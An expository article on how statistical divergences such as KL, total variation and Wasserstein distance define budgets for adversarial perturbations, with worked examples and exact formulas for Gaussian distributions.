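# Statistical divergences as limits on adversarial perturbations

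## What a divergence measures in an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the data a machine-learning model receives to make the model err. In the best-known case, image classification, an attacker alters a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a neural network that had labelled it correctly now labels it wrongly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Attackers can also alter the data from which a model learns, or the observations that reach a robot or controller. Any study of such attacks has to specify which changes it allows, since replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would also change a classifier's answer.

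That statement of allowed changes is the threat model. It usually consists of a distance $d$ and a budget $\epsilon$. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) gives the usual formal version. If a classifier correctly puts the input $x$ in class $c$, the attacker may choose any $z$ with $d(x,z)<\epsilon$, and $z$ is an adversarial example if the classifier puts it in another class. Most work on images computes $d$ from pixel differences. Statistical divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are, can also set the budget, but it is not obvious how to get even one distribution from a single altered photograph.

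### Pixel budgets and projected gradient descent

The common pixel distances are Lp norms. For a change $v$ with coordinates $v_i$, the norm is $\|v\|_p=(\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$. With $p=2$ this is the Euclidean length, and as $p$ grows to infinity it becomes the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any coordinate, $\max_i |v_i|$. The same budget allows different changes in different norms. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) notes that an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions permits a Euclidean length of up to $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, $\sqrt{784}=28$, so a limit of 0.1 per pixel allows a Euclidean length of up to 2.8.

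Researchers use these norms mostly for convenience. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, require an adversarial example to be imperceptible to humans as well as misclassified, but concede that imperceptibility is very hard to formalize. They use a small norm as a sufficient condition, since nobody will notice a change below some threshold. A small norm is not a necessary condition, because two images that look alike to people can lie far apart in an Lp norm, as Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) point out in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*.

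The standard way to search for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works for any set of allowed inputs, provided that one can find the nearest point in the set. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, write it in this general form. Let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and let $B$ be the set of allowed inputs around $x$. Each round takes a step and then projects:

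$$x^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{proj}_{B}\Big(x^{(t)}+\arg\max_{\|v\|\le\alpha} v^{\top}\nabla \ell(x^{(t)},y)\Big).$$

The attack takes a step of size at most $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then projects the result onto the nearest point in $B$ by Euclidean distance. This projection is trivial for an L-infinity budget. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step took the pixel to 0.55, the projection moves it back to 0.53. For other sets, the projection can be hard to compute. Adversarial training runs this search inside the training loop and fits the model to the attacked examples.

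### The divergences and a two-place calculation

Suppose a unit of mass is split between two points, left and right, one unit apart. Under $P$, each point holds half the mass. Under $Q$, the left point holds three quarters and the right holds one quarter.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two distributions, with the expectation under the one named first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

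Here $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ equals $\tfrac12\log\tfrac23+\tfrac12\log 2\approx 0.144$. In the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\approx 0.131$. The difference is small in this case, but it can be infinite, and several arguments about attacks depend on which distribution comes first.

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$. If the event is "the alarm goes off", total variation caps how much an attack can change the frequency of alarms, whatever rule the alarm follows. On a discrete space it also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which here gives $\tfrac12(\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac14$. *A quantitative Heppes Theorem and multivariate Bernoulli distributions* (2022) states that total variation is also the smallest probability that $X$ and $Y$ differ when $X$ is drawn from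 $P$ and $Y$ from $Q$, over all ways of linking the two draws. Some authors, including Peyré in his textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), drop the factor of one half, which makes the maximum 2 instead of 1.

Both quantities belong to the family of f-divergences. Choose a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$ and compute

$$D_\varphi(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i q_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right),$$

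with an extra term for any mass of $P$ on places where $Q$ has none. In the example the ratios are $2/3$ on the left and $2$ on the right. Taking $\varphi(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$ gives back the total variation of one quarter; $\varphi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives back the KL divergence of 0.144; and $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$, which yields Pearson's chi-squared divergence, gives $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac19+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac13$. Every member of the family has a property that matters a great deal for defences: if both distributions go through the same processing, whether deterministic or random, the divergence between the results cannot exceed the divergence between the inputs.

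None of these formulas contains the distance between left and right. In the words of Peyré and Cuturi's *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), such divergences work "without introducing any notion of mass transportation". The Wasserstein distance starts from exactly that notion. A transport plan $\pi$ is a table whose entry $\pi_{ij}$ says how much mass goes from place $x_i$ to place $y_j$. Its rows must add up to $P$ and its columns to $Q$. In the discrete form that *Quantization-based Bounds on the Wasserstein Metric* (2025) uses, with $\rho$ for the distance between places,

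$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\rho(x_i,y_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The optimal plan in the example moves one quarter of the mass one unit to the left, so $W_1=\tfrac14$ and $W_2=\sqrt{1/4}=\tfrac12$. $W_\infty$ depends only on the farthest that any mass moves, so $W_\infty=1$. If the two places are ten units apart instead, the Wasserstein distances become 2.5, 5 and 10, while the KL divergence and the total variation do not change.

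A tight limit on KL divergence also limits total variation and Wasserstein distance. Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and $W_1\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ on a space of diameter $D$. No similar bounds hold in the reverse direction.

### A six-pixel image

Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference between pixel norms and transport with a six-pixel image. They either move the picture one pixel to the right or make all the pixels greyer. Their drawing has no pixel values, so the numbers that follow are one possible choice.

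Let the image be a strip with brightness $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. Shifting it one pixel to the right gives $(0,1,1,1,0,0)$. Greying each pixel of the original by 0.4 gives $(0.6,0.6,0.6,0.4,0.4,0.4)$. To compute the divergences, we divide each strip by its total brightness of 3, which makes it a distribution over pixel positions.

| Measure | Shift by one pixel | Greying by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.4 |
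| L2 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein ($p=1$) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Total variation | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| KL, original image first | infinite | 0.51 |

The shift has the largest possible L-infinity distance because the first pixel goes from full brightness to none. It has the smaller Wasserstein distance of the two changes because all the brightness moves only one pixel. Greying moves two fifths of the brightness three pixels to the right, halfway across the image, which gives a Wasserstein distance of $0.4\times 3=1.2$.

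With only six pixels, the two measures rank greying and the shift in opposite orders only if the greying is stronger than one third. Below that, greying is smaller than the shift in both measures. In a wider image, weaker greying is enough to reverse the order. If the image is 28 pixels wide with a bright left half, greying by 0.1 has a Wasserstein size of $0.1\times 14=1.4$, against 1 for the one-pixel shift, while its L-infinity size is a tenth of the shift's. A budget in either measure thus allows changes that the other would rule out, and a model that withstands one kind of attack may still fail against the other.

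### Moving a single point

The infinite entry in the table comes from a pixel that is bright in the original and black in the shifted image, which makes the denominator of the ratio inside the logarithm zero. In the simplest case, all the mass of $P$ is at 0 and all the mass of $Q$ is at $a$, with $a\neq 0$. At the point 0 the ratio is one over zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite for the same reason at $a$. The event "the value is 0" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, so total variation is 1. Any transport plan must move all the mass from 0 to $a$, so the Wasserstein distance is $|a|$ for every $p$. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works through the case $a=10$ and notes that a measure based on overlap may not distinguish a separation of one unit from one of ten.

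The best-known version of this example is in *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), which takes a uniform distribution on a vertical line segment and moves the segment sideways by $\theta$. For any nonzero $\theta$, the KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions is infinite in both directions and the total variation is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as $\theta$ does. The paper sought a distance with a useful gradient for training image generators. In an adversarial attack, if an input is treated as an exact point, a finite KL budget forbids any change to it, even in the last decimal of one pixel.

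KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as any probability mass, however little, leaves the region that the reference distribution covers, while Wasserstein distance grows gradually with the amount of mass and the distance it travels. *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) illustrates this difference for distributions over a model's parameters. Suppose $P$ has all its mass at 0, and $Q$ has 99% at 0 and 1% at 1. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, but $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\log(1/0.99)\approx 0.01$, and total variation and $W_1$ are both 0.01.

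Adding noise can avoid an infinite divergence by spreading each point into a cloud, so that the clouds overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this as the typical remedy in generative modelling, but dislike it there because it blurs the images. A whole class of defences against adversarial attacks is based on it.

### What plays the part of the distribution

A divergence budget of 0.1 is meaningful only when the two distributions being compared are specified. Work on adversarial attacks has settled on four choices for this pair, and the same formula measures something different for each.

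An image can be treated as a distribution, with brightness as the mass and pixels as the locations, as in the six-pixel strip. Wu and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both do this, and they require the original and attacked images to have equal total brightness, so an attacker cannot simply brighten the picture. A small Wasserstein distance then means that moving a little brightness a short way turns the original into the attacked image. The distance is measured in pixel widths, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel.

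A divergence can also compare the distributions of noisy copies around a clean input and its attacked version. Pinot and colleagues study classifiers that add random Gaussian noise to every input before classifying it. A small divergence means that a noisy copy carries little information about which of the two inputs it came from. Since processing cannot increase an f-divergence, the divergence between the classifier's output distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions of noisy copies. For Gaussian noise of a fixed spread, the divergence depends only on the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker still has an ordinary L2 budget, and the divergence is used in the defender's proof. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies, relies on the same comparison.

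A third choice is the distribution of the dataset, in which each example is a point with equal mass. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses the worst expected loss over all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(P_N,Q)\le\epsilon$, where $P_N$ is the observed data. This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). A small distance means that the examples have moved little on average, but a few may still have moved far. With 100 examples and a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move every example by 0.1. The attacker can instead move a single example by 10 at $p=1$, or by 1 at $p=2$. The limit applies to each example separately only at $p=\infty$, as an ordinary per-input budget does. The distance can also restrict which parts of an example change. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) treats any label change as an infinite distance,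 so the attacker can change only the inputs.

The Wasserstein distance takes its units from the distance between locations, so a value for one image does not carry over to a dataset. Suppose the six-pixel strip is one of 1,000 images and the attacker shifts only that image. The Wasserstein distance between the original and the shifted version is 1 for the image, treated as mass over pixels, and $1.41/1000$ for the dataset, using Euclidean distance between images.

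For a system that acts over time, the divergence compares distributions over whole sequences of observations. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), the attacker lowers the victim's reward while keeping the KL divergence between the victim's clean and attacked trajectories at or below a threshold. When the threshold is zero, no test on the observations can reveal the attack. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) limits the average KL divergence per step and relates this rate to the time the victim needs to detect the attack. In both papers, a small divergence means that someone who knows how the undisturbed system behaves gains little evidence of an attack from watching the system.

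However, *Illusory Attacks* puts the clean trajectories first in the divergence, while *Balancing detectability and performance* puts the attacked transitions first. The 99-to-1 example above shows why the order matters. With the clean distribution first, an attack can have a divergence of only about 0.01 even though, in one episode out of a hundred, it shows the victim something impossible in the undisturbed system. A victim who knows the system would detect the attack from a single such observation. With the attacked distribution first, the same attack has infinite divergence, so it exceeds any finite budget.

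### Hard limits and penalties

An attacker can respect a divergence in two ways. Under a hard limit he solves

$$\max_z\ \ell(z,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x,z)\le\delta,$$

and any $z$ beyond $\delta$ is out of bounds however much damage it would do. Under a penalty he maximizes $\ell(z,y)-\lambda D(x,z)$ instead. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of divergence, and he goes on spending for as long as an extra unit raises the loss by more than $\lambda$.

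A hard limit on divergence and a penalty on it can produce the same attack on one input and different attacks on another. Suppose that $s$ units of divergence raise the loss by $10\sqrt{s}$ on one input and by $20\sqrt{s}$ on another. With a penalty of 5 per unit, the attacker uses 1 unit on the first and 4 on the second. A hard limit of 1 restricts the attacker to 1 unit on both, which is equivalent to a penalty of 5 per unit on the first input and 10 on the second. If the gain instead accelerates, for example as $s^2$ for $s$ between 0 and 2, the penalized attacker uses either 0 or 2 units, and no penalty makes the attacker stop at 1. So a claim of the form "accuracy under every attack of size at most $\delta$" needs the hard limit. A penalty is easier to optimize but controls the size of the attack only indirectly.

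In practice, attacks often use the penalty to enforce the limit. In each round of PGD, Wu and colleagues find the nearest transport plan whose transport cost is at most $\delta$. They guess a multiplier for the cost penalty and compute the best plan for it, then raise the multiplier if the plan's cost exceeds $\delta$ and lower it if not, halving the search interval each time. This converges to the right multiplier because the projection is a convex problem, even though the attack as a whole is not.

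### What each kind of evidence can establish

If its assumptions hold, a proof covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has devised yet. For instance, Pinot and colleagues prove that if the distribution of a randomized classifier's answers moves by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation whenever the input moves by at most $\alpha$, then attacks of size $\alpha$ raise the error rate by at most $\epsilon$. Researchers call such a result a certificate when it gives a guarantee for particular inputs. It does not show whether $\alpha$ was a sensible size to worry about.

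A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable at that budget, but a failed one may only show that the search was poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. Wu and colleagues attacked a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, within a Wasserstein budget of 0.005. At that same budget, the network kept 65.6% accuracy against the earlier method, which projects only approximately, and 3.4% against their own. Pinot and colleagues observe that most proposed defences eventually proved to give only limited protection.

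Researchers can calculate or simulate how damage trades off against detectability in simple models, such as a controller with known transition probabilities, because they specify the clean distribution themselves. For a real camera or network, that distribution has to be estimated, so a KL limit is only as reliable as the estimate.

Finding out whether people notice a change requires studies with human participants. No theorem about total variation is relevant to this question, and the norms and distances above are at best proxies for whether people notice. The results of human studies apply only to the images, viewing conditions and people tested, and they cannot show that a model is safe from changes that people overlook.

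## Exact formulas for Gaussian distributions

For most pairs of distributions, researchers have to estimate a divergence from samples or integrate it numerically. Gaussians are the main exception. KL divergence and the 2-Wasserstein distance have exact formulas for any two Gaussians, and total variation has one when they share a covariance. This is one reason so much theory about attacks starts from Gaussian noise, both in randomized smoothing and in models of sensors and controllers.

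Write $P_0=N(m_0,S_0)$ for a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with mean vector $m_0$ and covariance matrix $S_0$. The diagonal of $S_0$ holds the variance of each coordinate and the other entries hold the covariances between coordinates. In one dimension, $N(0,4)$ has mean 0 and variance 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The density is

$$p_0(x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (x-m_0)^\top S_0^{-1}(x-m_0)\big)}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\det S_0}}.$$

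The quadratic form in the exponent is the squared distance of $x$ from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The determinant grows with the volume over which the samples spread.

### KL divergence

For a second Gaussian $P_1=N(m_1,S_1)$ with an invertible covariance, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)=\tfrac12\Big[(m_0-m_1)^\top S_1^{-1}(m_0-m_1)+\operatorname{tr}(S_1^{-1}S_0)-d+\ln\frac{\det S_1}{\det S_0}\Big].$$

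The formula follows from subtracting the two log-densities and averaging the result under $P_0$. The factors of $2\pi$ cancel, and the determinants give the final logarithmic term. The quadratic form of $P_0$ averages to $d$, because each of the $d$ standardized coordinates has variance one. In the quadratic form of $P_1$, we can write $x-m_1$ as $(x-m_0)+(m_0-m_1)$. The first part contributes the trace, the second contributes the term in the means, and the cross term averages to zero.

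The term in the means is the squared shift, measured in standard deviations of $P_1$. The other three terms compare the spreads and add up to $\sum_i(\lambda_i-1-\ln\lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $S_1^{-1}S_0$. These eigenvalues are the ratios of the first variance to the second along $d$ suitable directions. Each summand is zero when the variances agree and positive otherwise, but it rises much faster when $P_0$ is wider than $P_1$ than when it is narrower. If $P_0$ has ten times the standard deviation of $P_1$ in one dimension, then $\lambda=100$ and the divergence is 47.2. With a tenth of the standard deviation, $\lambda=0.01$ and the divergence is 1.81. A limit that puts the attacked distribution first therefore restricts an attacker much less in making a sensor suspiciously steady than in making it erratic. The reverse holds if the clean distribution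 comes first.

When the covariances are equal, the spread terms vanish and half the squared shift remains. *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues, 2024) uses this simplification to study attacks on Gaussian models, where altered evidence shifts the mean of a victim's conclusion but not its covariance.

### The 2-Wasserstein distance

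The corresponding formula for transport is

$$W_2^2(P_0,P_1)=\|m_0-m_1\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(S_0+S_1-2\big(S_1^{1/2}S_0S_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the means, not divided by any variance. The trace is the smallest mean squared displacement needed to turn one distribution into the other once their means coincide. If the two covariances have the same principal axes, the trace reduces to the sum of squared differences between the standard deviations along those axes. In one dimension the formula becomes $(m_0-m_1)^2+(\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2$.

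Bhatia, Jain and Lim explain the derivation in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017). Suppose a transport plan pairs a random $X$ from $P_0$ with a random $Y$ from $P_1$, and let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and those of $Y$. The expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\|m_0-m_1\|^2+\operatorname{tr}S_0+\operatorname{tr}S_1-2\operatorname{tr}K,$$

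so the cheapest plan is the one with the largest $\operatorname{tr}K$. The plan cannot have any $K$ it likes, since the joint covariance matrix of $X$ and $Y$ must be positive semidefinite. That condition holds exactly when $K=S_0^{1/2}CS_1^{1/2}$ for some matrix $C$ that never lengthens a vector. The largest trace over all such $C$ is the sum of the singular values of $S_1^{1/2}S_0^{1/2}$, which equals $\operatorname{tr}(S_1^{1/2}S_0S_1^{1/2})^{1/2}$. A joint Gaussian with the best $K$ always exists, so a valid plan attains the bound.

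Only the last sentence of this argument uses the Gaussian shape. For any other pair of distributions with the same means and covariances, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on $W_2^2$, which can be loose. For example, a variable that equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard Gaussian. The formula gives zero for this pair, but the true 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.64. The same limitation applies to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses this formula to compare sets of images.

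Several people found the result at about the same time. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) credits Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), Dowson and Landau (1982), Givens and Shortt (1984) and Knott and Smith (1984). Earlier, in a 1957 paper, Maurice Fréchet had taken up Paul Lévy's proposal to measure the distance between two probability distributions by the best way of linking them. According to Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, Dowson and Landau extended Fréchet's one-dimensional result to Gaussians in several dimensions. Physicists had found the trace term separately. *Bures-Wasserstein geometry for positive-definite Hermitian matrices and their trace-one subset* (2020) attributes it to work by Helstrom and Bures on the similarity of quantum states, which is why many papers call its square root the Bures distance.

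Two further properties matter for attacks. First, the formula contains no matrix inverse, so it still works when a covariance is zero. For example, the squared distance from a point mass at $a$ to $N(m,S)$ is $\|a-m\|^2+\operatorname{tr}S$, whereas the KL divergence between them is infinite. Second, when mass moves from one Gaussian to another along the optimal plan, its distribution stays Gaussian throughout, as *Schrödinger encounters Fisher and Rao* (2021) notes for Gaussians with the same mean. The distribution halfway from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0,4)$ is $N(0,2.25)$, which has standard deviation 1.5.

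### Total variation for equal covariances

Suppose both Gaussians have covariance $S$. The distance between their means in standard deviations, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is

$$D=\sqrt{(m_0-m_1)^\top S^{-1}(m_0-m_1)}.$$

Because the quadratic terms cancel, the log-ratio of the densities is linear in $x$:

$$L(x)=\ln\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}=(m_0-m_1)^\top S^{-1}\Big(x-\frac{m_0+m_1}{2}\Big).$$

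$L$ is a linear function of a Gaussian vector, so it is also Gaussian. It has mean $D^2/2$ under $P_0$ and $-D^2/2$ under $P_1$, with variance $D^2$ under both. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$ is the mean of $L$ under $P_0$, so it equals $D^2/2$, and by symmetry $\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)$ has the same value.

Total variation requires the event whose probability changes most. That event contains every point where $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$, or in other words every point where $L$ is positive. Its probability is $\Phi(D/2)$ under $P_0$ and $1-\Phi(D/2)$ under $P_1$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $t$. The difference is

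$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=2\Phi(D/2)-1.$$

For small $D$, the exact total variation is close to $0.4D$. Pinsker's inequality gives $D/2$, which is about 25% too large, and becomes useless once $D$ reaches 2 because it then allows a total variation of 1. *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications* (Xu, Bello and Honorio, 2020) uses another inequality, equivalent to $\mathrm{TV}\le 1-\tfrac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, whose bound stays below 1 for any finite divergence. This bound is also loose, since at $D=5$ it guarantees an overlap between the distributions of only about two parts in a million, while the exact overlap is about one part in eighty.

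The formula can be inverted to find the largest shift in the mean that a total variation budget permits. A budget of 0.1 allows a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, use a similar inversion for an adversary who may inspect a large sample and alter a share $\epsilon$ of it. They show that, for shares above one quarter, the adversary can make it impossible to tell reliably which of two candidate Gaussians has the true mean if the total variation between them is at most $2\epsilon$, less a small correction for sample size. The factor of two arises because the adversary can corrupt the data under either candidate, so each case needs to be moved only halfway toward the other. Ignoring the correction, an adversary who controls 40% of the sample can hide a gap of up to 2.56 standard deviations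 between the means, and one who controls 49% can hide up to 4.65. The gap grows without limit as the share approaches one half, but only as the square root of a logarithm.

### Worked numbers and the choice of units

Suppose the error of a vehicle's position sensor has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attacker shifts the mean reading by 0.5 metres. Then $D=0.5$, so the KL divergence is $0.5^2/2=0.125$ and total variation is $2\Phi(0.25)-1=0.197$. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 metres. If a better sensor reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 metres, the same shift gives $D=5$. The KL divergence rises a hundredfold, to 12.5, and total variation rises to 0.988, but the Wasserstein distance is still 0.5 metres.

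When the spread changes from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0,4)$, the optimal transport plan doubles every value, and the Wasserstein distance is $2-1=1$. The KL divergence is $\tfrac12(\tfrac14-1+\ln4)=0.318$ with the narrow distribution first and $\tfrac12(4-1-\ln4)=0.807$ with the wide one first. The two densities are equal at $x=\pm1.36$. The narrow Gaussian has 82.6% of its mass between these points and the wide one has 50.3%, so the total variation is the difference, 0.323.

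In two dimensions, an attacker can change a Gaussian distribution without changing the distribution of either coordinate alone. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attack changes their correlation from $+0.6$ to $-0.6$. The sum and the difference of the coordinates, each divided by $\sqrt2$, are independent with variances 1.6 and 0.4, and the attack swaps those variances. The variance ratios are 4 and $\tfrac14$, so the KL divergence is $\tfrac12(4+\tfrac14-2)=1.125$. The squared Wasserstein distance is $2(\sqrt{1.6}-\sqrt{0.4})^2=0.8$. Symmetry also lets us compute the total variation distance exactly. The event that best distinguishes the two distributions is that the sum is larger in absolute value than the difference. Its probability falls from 0.705 to 0.295, so the total variation distance is about 0.41.

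| Clean and attacked distributions | KL, clean first | KL, attacked first | Total variation | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 to 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.5 |
| Mean 0 to 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation 1 to 2, mean 0 | 0.318 | 0.807 | 0.323 | 1 |
| Correlation $+0.6$ to $-0.6$ | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.410 | 0.894 |

The first two rows differ only in the noise, which changes the f-divergences but not the Wasserstein distance. The f-divergences depend on the size of the shift relative to the noise, while Wasserstein distance is in the units of the data. Switching from metres to centimetres therefore changes only the last column. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, state more generally that no invertible transformation of the data changes total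 variation. The same is true of every f-divergence.

The right unit depends on what the budget is supposed to limit. If it is meant to keep the victim from noticing the perturbation, the sensor's noise level is the natural unit, because a shift of half a metre is hidden in the readings of a poor sensor but stands out in those of a good one. Metres are the natural unit for limiting the risk of a collision, since half a metre is the same physical distance with either sensor.

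The two budgets also allow differently shaped sets of shifts. Suppose the noise has variance 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other. A KL budget of 0.125 lets the attacker shift the mean by up to 0.5 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second, so the allowed shifts form an ellipse. A Wasserstein budget of 0.5 allows a shift of up to 0.5 in any direction.

Small shifts in many coordinates can add up to a large divergence. We again use the grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to each pixel, and let an attacker brighten every pixel by 0.03. For a single pixel, the KL divergence is 0.0072 and total variation is 0.048. KL divergence is additive over independent coordinates, so it is $784\times0.0072=5.64$ for the whole image. The Euclidean length of the shift is 0.84, so $D=3.36$ and total variation is 0.907. An observer who saw only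 one noisy pixel would do little better than guessing, but one who knew both candidate images and used all the pixels would rarely be wrong.

Repeated observation has the same effect. The average of 100 independent readings from the poor sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the second row of the table applies to the 100 readings together.

### Bounds and algorithms for unequal covariances

In one dimension, different variances cause no difficulty, because the densities cross at no more than two points and $\Phi$ gives the mass between them. In several dimensions, the boundary of the best event is a quadratic surface, and nobody has found a comparably simple formula for the probability on each side of it.

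Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad supply bounds for the case of equal means in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018). Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ now stand for the eigenvalues of $S_0^{-1}S_1-I$, the relative changes in variance, and let $\rho=\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. Then

$$\frac{1}{100}\min\{1,\rho\}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(N(m,S_0),N(m,S_1)\big)\;\le\;\frac32\,\rho .$$

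The upper bound follows from Pinsker's inequality and the KL formula. For the lower bound, a linear change of coordinates first makes the coordinates independent. If any single variance has changed by a tenth or more, the total variation in that coordinate alone is at least 0.01. The full total variation is at least as large, because dropping coordinates cannot increase it. If every change is smaller and $\rho$ is at most 0.17, an expansion of the densities gives a lower bound of $\rho/100$. If many small changes together push $\rho$ above 0.17, the proof drops just enough coordinates for the expansion to apply.

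They also treat one-dimensional Gaussians in which both the mean and the variance differ:

$$\frac{1}{200}\min\Big\{1,\max\Big\{\frac{|\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2|}{\sigma_0^2},\frac{40|m_0-m_1|}{\sigma_0}\Big\}\Big\}\le\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{3|\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2|}{2\sigma_0^2}+\frac{|m_0-m_1|}{2\sigma_0}.$$

The part of the lower bound that concerns the mean has a short proof. A value drawn from the second Gaussian exceeds the second mean with probability one half, whatever the variance. For the first Gaussian, this probability is one half minus the mass between the two means. Total variation is therefore at least that mass, which is more than a fifth if the means are at least one standard deviation apart. For smaller shifts, the same argument shows that total variation is more than a fifth of the shift measured in standard deviations. For the half-metre shift with the poor sensor, this gives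 a lower bound of 0.1, which is tighter than the displayed lower bound of 0.005. The true value is 0.197, and the displayed upper bound is 0.25.

The constants in the equal-mean theorem are too loose to set a budget for changes of variance. For $N(0,1)$ against $N(0,4)$, the theorem's lower bound on total variation is 0.01 and its upper bound is above 1, while the true value is 0.323. If the variance rises only from 1 to 1.1, the bounds are 0.001 and 0.15, and the true value is 0.023. The theorem does establish that total variation shrinks in proportion to $\rho$ as a change in covariance shrinks, with constants that do not depend on the dimension.

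A tighter range for moderate changes comes from the overlap $B=\int\sqrt{p_0p_1}$, which has an exact formula for any two Gaussians:

$$B=\frac{(\det S_0\det S_1)^{1/4}}{(\det \bar S)^{1/2}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac18(m_0-m_1)^\top\bar S^{-1}(m_0-m_1)\Big),\qquad \bar S=\tfrac12(S_0+S_1).$$

Total variation lies between $1-B$ and $\sqrt{1-B^2}$. This gives a range of 0.106 to 0.447 for $N(0,1)$ against $N(0,4)$, and 0.2 to 0.6 for the reversed correlation. The lower bound is weak for small changes because it shrinks with the square of the change. For $N(0,1)$ against $N(0,1.1)$ it is 0.0006, below the 0.001 from the theorem with the crude constants.

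Adding up the total variation along separate directions does not bound the general case. In the reversed-correlation example, the total variation is zero for each coordinate but 0.410 for the pair. Arbas, Ashtiani and Liaw (2023), in *Polynomial Time and Private Learning of Unbounded Gaussian Mixture Models*, instead compare the full covariance matrices. They take $\Delta$ to be the larger of two numbers: the Mahalanobis length of the mean shift under $S_0$, and the square root of the summed squared entries of $S_0^{-1/2}S_1S_0^{-1/2}-I$. They prove that if total variation is below $1/600$, it lies between $\Delta/200$ and $\Delta/\sqrt2$. This determines how total variation scales when both the mean and the covariance differ, but only for distributions that are already almost indistinguishable. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) restates the equal-mean bounds and cites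 Barabesi and Pratelli (2024) for alternatives in high dimensions.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues improve greatly on the factor of 100 with an algorithm that provably approximates the total variation between any two Gaussians to any chosen relative error $\epsilon$. The algorithm first changes coordinates so that both Gaussians become products of independent one-dimensional Gaussians, which leaves total variation unchanged. It then divides each axis into finitely many cells and applies an existing algorithm for products of discrete distributions. In $n$ dimensions, the deterministic version needs on the order of $n^3/\epsilon^2$ arithmetic operations, up to logarithmic factors, plus the diagonalization of two matrices. The discrete step probably can't be made both exact and efficient, because such a method could also count the solutions of arbitrary logical formulas, which computer scientists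 believe is intractable.

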